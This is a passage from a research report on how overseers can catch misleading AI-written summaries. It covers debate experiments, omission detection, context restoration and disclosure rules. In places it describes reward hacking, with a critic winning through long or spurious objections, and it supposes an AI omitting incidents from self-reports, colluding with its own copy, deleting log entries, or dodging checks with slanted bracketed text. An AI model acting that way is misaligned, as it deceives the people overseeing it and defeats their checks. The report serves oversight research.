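Kenton and colleagues also questioned how realistic consultancy is, since few real advisers are wrong half the time. When they let the adviser choose which answer to defend, it picked the right one 88% of the time on the tasks with a hidden article. But judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

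An opponent made judges much better at spotting the adviser's wrong choices, but it also talked them out of some right ones. Since most of the choices were right, judges on these tasks were more accurate overall without the opponent. Whether to use one therefore depends on which kind of mistake would do more harm. If wrongly delaying a release would lose a week, but wrongly approving it could lose customers' files, a manager should accept more false alarms to catch more bad releases.

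### Newer models, mixed results

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that, for programming problems and visual logic puzzles, an opponent can help even when the judge sees everything. One model proposed a solution, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison was fairer to the single adviser than in most earlier studies, because the adviser didn't have to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

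In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Rebuttals after the first critique changed almost nothing.

The other two pairings showed no benefit. In both, the critic had little to offer because it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking of its own. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, reviewers found that the judge had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It often repeated the critic's claims instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but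 a human supervisor could plausibly make the same mistake, because an expert-looking objection may make it feel as if the checking has been done.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment with people. Judges answered questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers. The experiment had no hidden text and no quotation tool. The researchers picked judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which is why accuracy started near or below 50%.

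| Judge | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84% | 77% |

People gained from debate but not from consultancy, as in the earlier studies, though consultancy made them more confident. Among the model judges, results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in debates could be chance, but its drop in consultancies probably wasn't. Models that start at 85% have little to gain because they already have most of the facts.

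People reached only 58% accuracy after these debates, compared with 88% in Khan and colleagues' study. Verified quotations may account for some of that gap. Without a source or checked passages, a judge has to decide which of two confident accounts sounds more likely. But the topics, judges and starting beliefs also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the quotations mattered. Repeating these debates with checked quotations from published sources would answer this.

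These studies all used debate to help a judge make a decision. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Training matters here because a system trained for approval can learn to mislead. They rewarded a Gemini 2.5 Flash model for mathematics solutions that convinced a weaker model. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct solutions stayed roughly steady for much longer. Peak accuracy was about 75%, compared with 73% without the critic.

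The critic could learn to cheat as well. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room for explanation. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Requiring verified quotations might make spurious objections harder to write, but neither group tried it. In mathematics, a critic can quote a line of a solution accurately and still wrongly claim that it contains an error.

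### From short stories to reports, code and safety tests

A verified quotation from fiction usually establishes the fact as well as the wording, because the source can't be wrong about its own events. If the narrator describes a character refusing a gold watch, the character refused it. A research report, however, can contain a faulty measurement or an unjustified conclusion. Two advisers who quote it accurately may reveal a contradiction, but if the report is consistently wrong, their debate will lead the judge to the wrong answer.

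Research reports also draw on much more material than a single story. A longer source gives a wrong adviser more passages to choose from and makes it harder for an opponent to find the one that matters. Michael and colleagues expect single advisers to become more dangerous as the amount of evidence grows. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would still work if the advisers could quote from a whole scientific literature. Today's models can search far more text than GPT-4-Turbo could, which should help both sides, but no result here shows which side it would help more.

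The programming results are the closest evidence for code reviews. A critic that claims a program is faulty can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can run the program on that input. This is stronger evidence than any quotation from the code because it demonstrates the fault directly. A quoted line can look harmless when the fault lies in how it interacts with another file, or in a missing check. But those tasks were self-contained problems with automatic tests. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether a critic helps to judge qualities that no test measures, such as how easy a change will be to maintain, and they only hypothesize that it would help with work that is harder to check.

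Safety evidence is further from what the researchers tested. The advisers played assigned roles or chose answers they thought were right, and had no stake in being released or avoiding changes to their training. Khan and colleagues note that training had inclined their models towards honesty, and that it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. If an AI system reports on its own behaviour and a copy of it plays the opponent, both might gain from omitting the same incident. The results don't cover that case, because the researchers set the advisers against each other in every debate over a hidden source.

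The source may also be incomplete. In the experiments, both advisers had the full story, and everyone agreed on what it was. An AI agent's activity log might omit an action because the logging software never recorded it or because the agent deleted the entry. An opponent could then read every remaining line and quote it accurately without learning about the missing action.

The experiments also measured whether judges chose the right one of two answers to a set question. Khan and colleagues showed that advisers limited to genuine quotations can help a judge make that choice. They didn't test what else the judges knew about the story, so we don't know how much of it the judges understood or which important events they missed. A manager reading a summary usually wants a fair picture of the whole report, including problems they hadn't thought to ask about.

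## What can be added to quotation to catch misleading selection?

An opponent in a debate can quote what an adviser left out, but most summaries come with no opponent. Researchers have tried to automate parts of the opponent's job, usually for purposes other than checking quotations. They have tested few of these methods on summaries made of verified quotations, so how well the methods would work there is often a guess.

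### Putting the context back

The simplest remedy is to print the sentences on either side of a quotation. This works when the missing context is nearby, as with Darwin's remark about the eye, which he answers in the next sentence. The added sentences are also verbatim, so the program that checks the quotation can check them too.

In many documents, the context is further away. In *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) studied what people need to understand an extracted passage. Earlier work had found that the paragraph and the titles of the section and article were enough for 80% to 90% of Wikipedia sentences. For passages from scientific papers, the paragraph and titles were enough only 20% of the time, or 50% with the abstract added. A test report full of defined terms is probably more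 like a scientific paper than a Wikipedia article.

The alternative is to edit the passage so that it makes sense alone, which researchers call *decontextualisation*. The edited version must keep the meaning the original had in its context. Newman and colleagues add that readers must be able to see every change, so their method marks each one with square brackets.

The summary that quotes only the first and last sentences of the test report leaves the manager to guess what "this" means. With an explanation added in brackets, the last sentence would read "We do not recommend release until this [the deletion of files without permission] is fixed." A program can still verify the quoted words by removing the bracketed ones and matching the rest. But the system writes the bracketed words itself, so one trained to favour release could write "[a minor permissions fault]" and still pass the check.

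Newman and colleagues add context to a passage in three steps: write the questions a newcomer to the passage would ask, answer them from the document, and work the answers into the passage. This is slow even for experts. Five computer scientists took about five minutes per passage from a scientific paper, compared with a minute and a half for Wikipedia. Four of them found that some explanations contained terms that also needed explaining.

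The best language-model method scored only 0.146 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well its added words matched those of human editors. The score probably understates the quality of the edits, since two good explanations can use different words. The models also date from 2023. They could rewrite a passage easily but had difficulty identifying what was missing from it.

Restoring all the context would turn the summary back into the report, so a system needs to tell which context matters. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose that missing context matters only if restoring it would change a fact-checker's verdict. One of their examples is the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and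 mark the claim false, even though this doesn't contradict the original sentence. By contrast, "the court" in a claim about halting the Florida recount for Bush needs no explanation, because it could refer to only one court.

To run the test, a model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible. The system then searches for evidence on each version separately and decides whether the evidence supports that version. Metropolitansky and Larson applied this to claims that four programs had extracted from answers by Microsoft's Copilot. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the program and the search engine. Some of those differences may come from chance variation in the search results rather than from missing context.

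This test would have to change before it could catch a slanted selection. "The model passed 18 of 20 tests" is true with or without the rest of the report, so the verdict on it stays the same even though the manager's decision changes. A useful version would check whether restoring a passage changes the answer to the reader's question, but nobody seems to have tried this on quotations.

QuoteCSE, the program described in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, looks for quotations that distort what a speaker meant. In one example from its Korean news data, an expert said the country "may end up like Greece" if it neglected its finances. The headline quoted him as saying that a Greek-style debt crisis was on the horizon.

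The developers trained QuoteCSE on about 69,000 articles to represent each quotation as a list of numbers. Training moved the numbers for a headline quotation closer to those for the most similar quotation in the article and further from those for the others. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether the headline had kept the speaker's meaning.

QuoteCSE scored an F1 of 0.77 on 1,600 headlines that journalism students had labelled, about half of them distorted. F1 combines the share of distorted quotations that a program finds with the share of its warnings that are right. A standard language model trained on the labelled examples scored 0.754. QuoteCSE tended to raise false alarms when a headline fairly combined two quotations.

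However, the researchers excluded headlines whose quotation appeared word for word in the article, because string matching could handle those. This left out verified quotations. QuoteCSE compares a headline quotation with its closest match in the article, so a verbatim quotation would almost certainly pass. The method is better suited to checking connecting text and quotations that fail string matching.

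### Finding what a summary leaves out

Showing the context around one quotation may not reveal that another is missing. A checker has to compare the whole set of quotations with the source, and language models have been bad at this kind of comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The best average score was 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on changes to software code. When three of the models had to find inserted lines instead, they scored at least 86.

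Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which picks out relevant parts of a text, has nothing to pick out where text is missing. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average.

Those models are long out of date, and a summary made of verified quotations doesn't need a model for this step. A program that has matched every quotation to its place in the source can also list every sentence the summary doesn't quote. It could mark each gap for the reader, for example with "12 sentences omitted". This is an advantage of quotation over free writing. Some omitted sentences will repeat facts already in the summary, and someone still has to decide which of the others matter.

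When a summary is freely worded, it is hard to check even whether it includes a particular fact. In COVERAGE-TRACE, Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should drop more if the summary contains the fact. When a summary that lacked the fact was compared with one that included it, this measure correctly identified the one lacking it 76% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to between 59% and 62% after the researchers adjusted for the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning. Someone must also choose which fact to check.

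*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests whether models can spot an important omission without knowing where to look. The researchers removed a known fact from clinical notes to produce 293 flawed versions, and kept 112 complete notes. AI checkers then compared each note with the transcript of the consultation.

| How the AI checked the note | Flawed notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
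|---|---|---|
| Eight scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy and completeness, averaged | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| A checker already in use, with an added instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| A list of about 62 facts, with a flag if any is not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| A list of facts graded by importance, with a flag only if a critical one is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt to list the facts and then check each, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

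Asking for an overall score hardly helped to catch omissions. Eight general-purpose checkers, including the one in the first row, scored a note with an omission below the correct version only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. When the note instead had an added or altered statement, they scored it lower 79% to 94% of the time.

Detection improved when the checker had many specific questions to answer instead of one vague one. In the fourth method, a model lists the facts before any model sees the note, so gaps in the note can't influence the list. The rule applies to each critical fact separately because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average.

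Even the two best methods missed most omissions. They did better on critical ones, of which the graded list caught 39.7% and the single prompt caught 58.9%. They nearly always missed an omission when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere, where a careful reader might find it. Most of the other checkers had no room to reason, but letting a plain checker reason closed only about half the gap between it and a fact-by-fact check.

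The settings also didn't transfer to notes from commercial products. With its original threshold, the single prompt would have flagged about 44% of the notes in which reviewers found no fault.

Past summaries can also help identify which facts matter. *OmitEHR* trained a model on records from 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences clinicians would include in their summaries. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter, and a language model checks which of them are missing from the summary. In the clinicians' review described earlier, this method found more real omissions than one in which a language model judged importance. The check costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

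This approach needs a large archive of trustworthy summaries, which a company testing a new kind of AI model is unlikely to have. A model trained on such an archive could also learn to ignore whatever past authors usually left out.

These methods can't find evidence in another document, which was the main problem in the research on inclusion body myositis. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for omissions in a news story by comparing it with similar stories from the days before. They then use a language model to suggest possible reasons for the omissions, such as harmless shortening or an attempt to manipulate readers.

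Adding this comparison to misinformation detectors improved their F1 scores by 5.4% on average. The scores measure how well the detectors identified misinformation, not whether they found the right omissions. The approach might still help with neglected research, because it finds documents by similarity rather than by citation count.

### Asking the same questions of the source and the summary

Specific questions worked, so they may also help check the manager's summary. A model that has seen only the test report writes the questions that someone deciding on a release would need to ask. A second model answers them from the report, then again from the summary alone.

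| Question | Answer from the report | Answer from "The model passed 18 of 20 tests." |
|---|---|---|
| How many tests did the model pass? | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| What happened in the failed tests? | It deleted files without permission | Can't tell |
| Do the testers recommend release? | Not until someone fixes the fault | Can't tell |

The two gaps correspond to the two sentences the summary should add. But the questions have to be specific. "Did the model fail any tests?" would have the same answer in both texts, because "18 of 20" implies two failures. The list also has to be short, since any useful summary leaves out most facts, which is why the clinical checker with 62 facts flagged almost every complete note.

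The second model must be able to reply that it can't tell, or it might guess that the testers approved. Taking some questions from a standard list also helps, because a model that has read only the report may not ask about something the report leaves out, such as whether anyone could recover the deleted files.

Researchers have long used questions to evaluate freely written summaries. The clinical study, the closest evidence on serious omissions, suggests that a check like this would catch some but far from all of them.

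Comparing two summaries written for opposite aims, as suggested earlier, removes the need to write the questions. A program could show the reader every passage that only one of the summaries quotes. This would be a one-round version of debate, with some of the same weaknesses, and so far it is only a proposal.

### What the checking model needs to see

Checking every summary against a long source is expensive, so a developer might want to give the checker only part of the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied what information a model needs to find errors in AI-written text. In their main comparison, the same model judged the same text with and without the source.

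Access to the source mattered more than the quality of the model. Three models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 were tested on 1,100 claims. They scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

The checker found nearly as many of these errors when given a small part of the source as when given all of it. In a test on answers to questions, it found 90.8% of the errors using only the three sentences most similar to each claim, about 11% of the source, and 92.7% using the whole source. The shorter input led to slightly more false alarms.

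This shortcut would be risky for detecting misleading selection. The study mostly concerns errors in the text under review, and it is sensible to look for those by checking the most similar source sentences. But the passage that changes what a quotation means to the reader may not resemble the quotation, and may be thirty pages away. If the system that chose the quotations also chose what the checker saw, the checker and the reader could both miss the same evidence.

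Kumar and colleagues also found that a good example summary can make a checker worse. When they gave the checker a human-written summary as well as the news article, it wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. They think it treated information missing from the human summary as unsupported, even when the article contained it. An article can be summarised fairly in many ways, so one fair summary is a poor standard for judging another. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

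A checker may be unable to use the source even when it is supplied. On summaries of long documents, supplying the source raised the score only from 68.9% to 70.0%. The main checker was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer current, so newer models may do better.

Acting on a bad check can also do harm. When models revised their answers using feedback from a checker that wasn't given the instructions, the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling them to revise without feedback raised it from 84% to 87%. A company should measure how often the problems the checker flags are real before letting a system rewrite summaries automatically.

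### Rules that limit the choice in advance

How strongly a set of quotations supports a conclusion depends on the rule used to select them. Fixing the rule in advance would address this directly. The mathematics of such rules is well understood, but nobody seems to have tested them on summaries made of verified quotations.

A stated rule helps only if someone can check that the system followed it. "Quote the most important passages" is too vague to check mechanically. If the rule is "quote every sentence that contains *fail*, *error* or *recommend*", a program can search the source for matching sentences that the summary omits. It can then reject the summary for leaving something out, which a check on individual quotations can't do. The rule misses failures that the report describes in other words, and an author who knows the rule could deliberately avoid the listed words. It might also select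 hundreds of sentences from a long report.

Another option is a template with required sections for failures, limitations and contrary findings. The system would have to write "none found" in any section it left empty, and anyone with the source could disprove that claim if it were false.

Even if a summary must include a section for criticism, a slanted system can fill it with the mildest criticism it finds, much as the presenter in Gao's model keeps some unfavourable data to look credible. The closest thing to a test of required content is the clinical checker that flags any missing critical fact, and it caught about two in five critical omissions.

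Random sampling removes slant from the selection, provided that a program draws the passages and nobody can redraw them until they look good. But it can easily miss a single decisive sentence. Five sentences drawn from a 40-sentence report have only a 12.5% chance of including any particular one. If ten sentences describe failures, the sample will include at least one of them 78% of the time. Random passages are better at showing what is common in a report than at finding a rare but important exception. They could appear beside the chosen quotations so that readers can compare the two.

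A company can also pick whole summaries at random and have people compare them with their sources. This works better against frequent accidents than against rare, deliberate distortion. If a system distorts one summary in a hundred, checking 20 gives an 18% chance of finding a distorted one, and reaching 95% takes about 300 checks. Checking more of the summaries where the system could benefit from distortion would improve the odds.

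### Legal duties to complete the picture

In American federal courts, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers partial quotation. If one side in a trial introduces part of a statement, the other side can require the introduction of any other part, or any separate statement, that in fairness belongs with it. Since December 2023, the rule has also covered unrecorded spoken statements, and it applies even if the added material would normally be inadmissible as hearsay.

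Under the rule, the other side in a trial can insist on adding the missing part of a quotation immediately. The committee that drafted the rule worried that a correction later in the trial might not undo the first impression, which fits McGlone's finding about quotations out of context. The equivalent for an AI summary is to print the missing passage beside the quotation instead of correcting the summary later. The rule doesn't bring in the whole document, and a judge settles disputes about what fairness requires. But the rule only works if an opponent knows what is missing and has a reason to object.

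Securities law puts the duty on the speaker instead. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, investors complained that a company hadn't told them how upcoming limits on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened its oil-storage business, and argued that regulations required it to disclose such trends. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument because the anti-fraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. It contrasted that rule with another law that does penalise companies for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file before offering securities to the public.

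A company could apply both duties to an AI summariser. Under the half-truth duty, a system that quotes the 18 passes must also quote the failures and the advice against release. That duty might not apply if the system quotes almost nothing about the tests, so the company would also need a list of required contents. Someone must also enforce these duties. Investors who lose money have a reason to sue and can demand internal documents, but a manager who reads a misleading summary may never find out that it was misleading.
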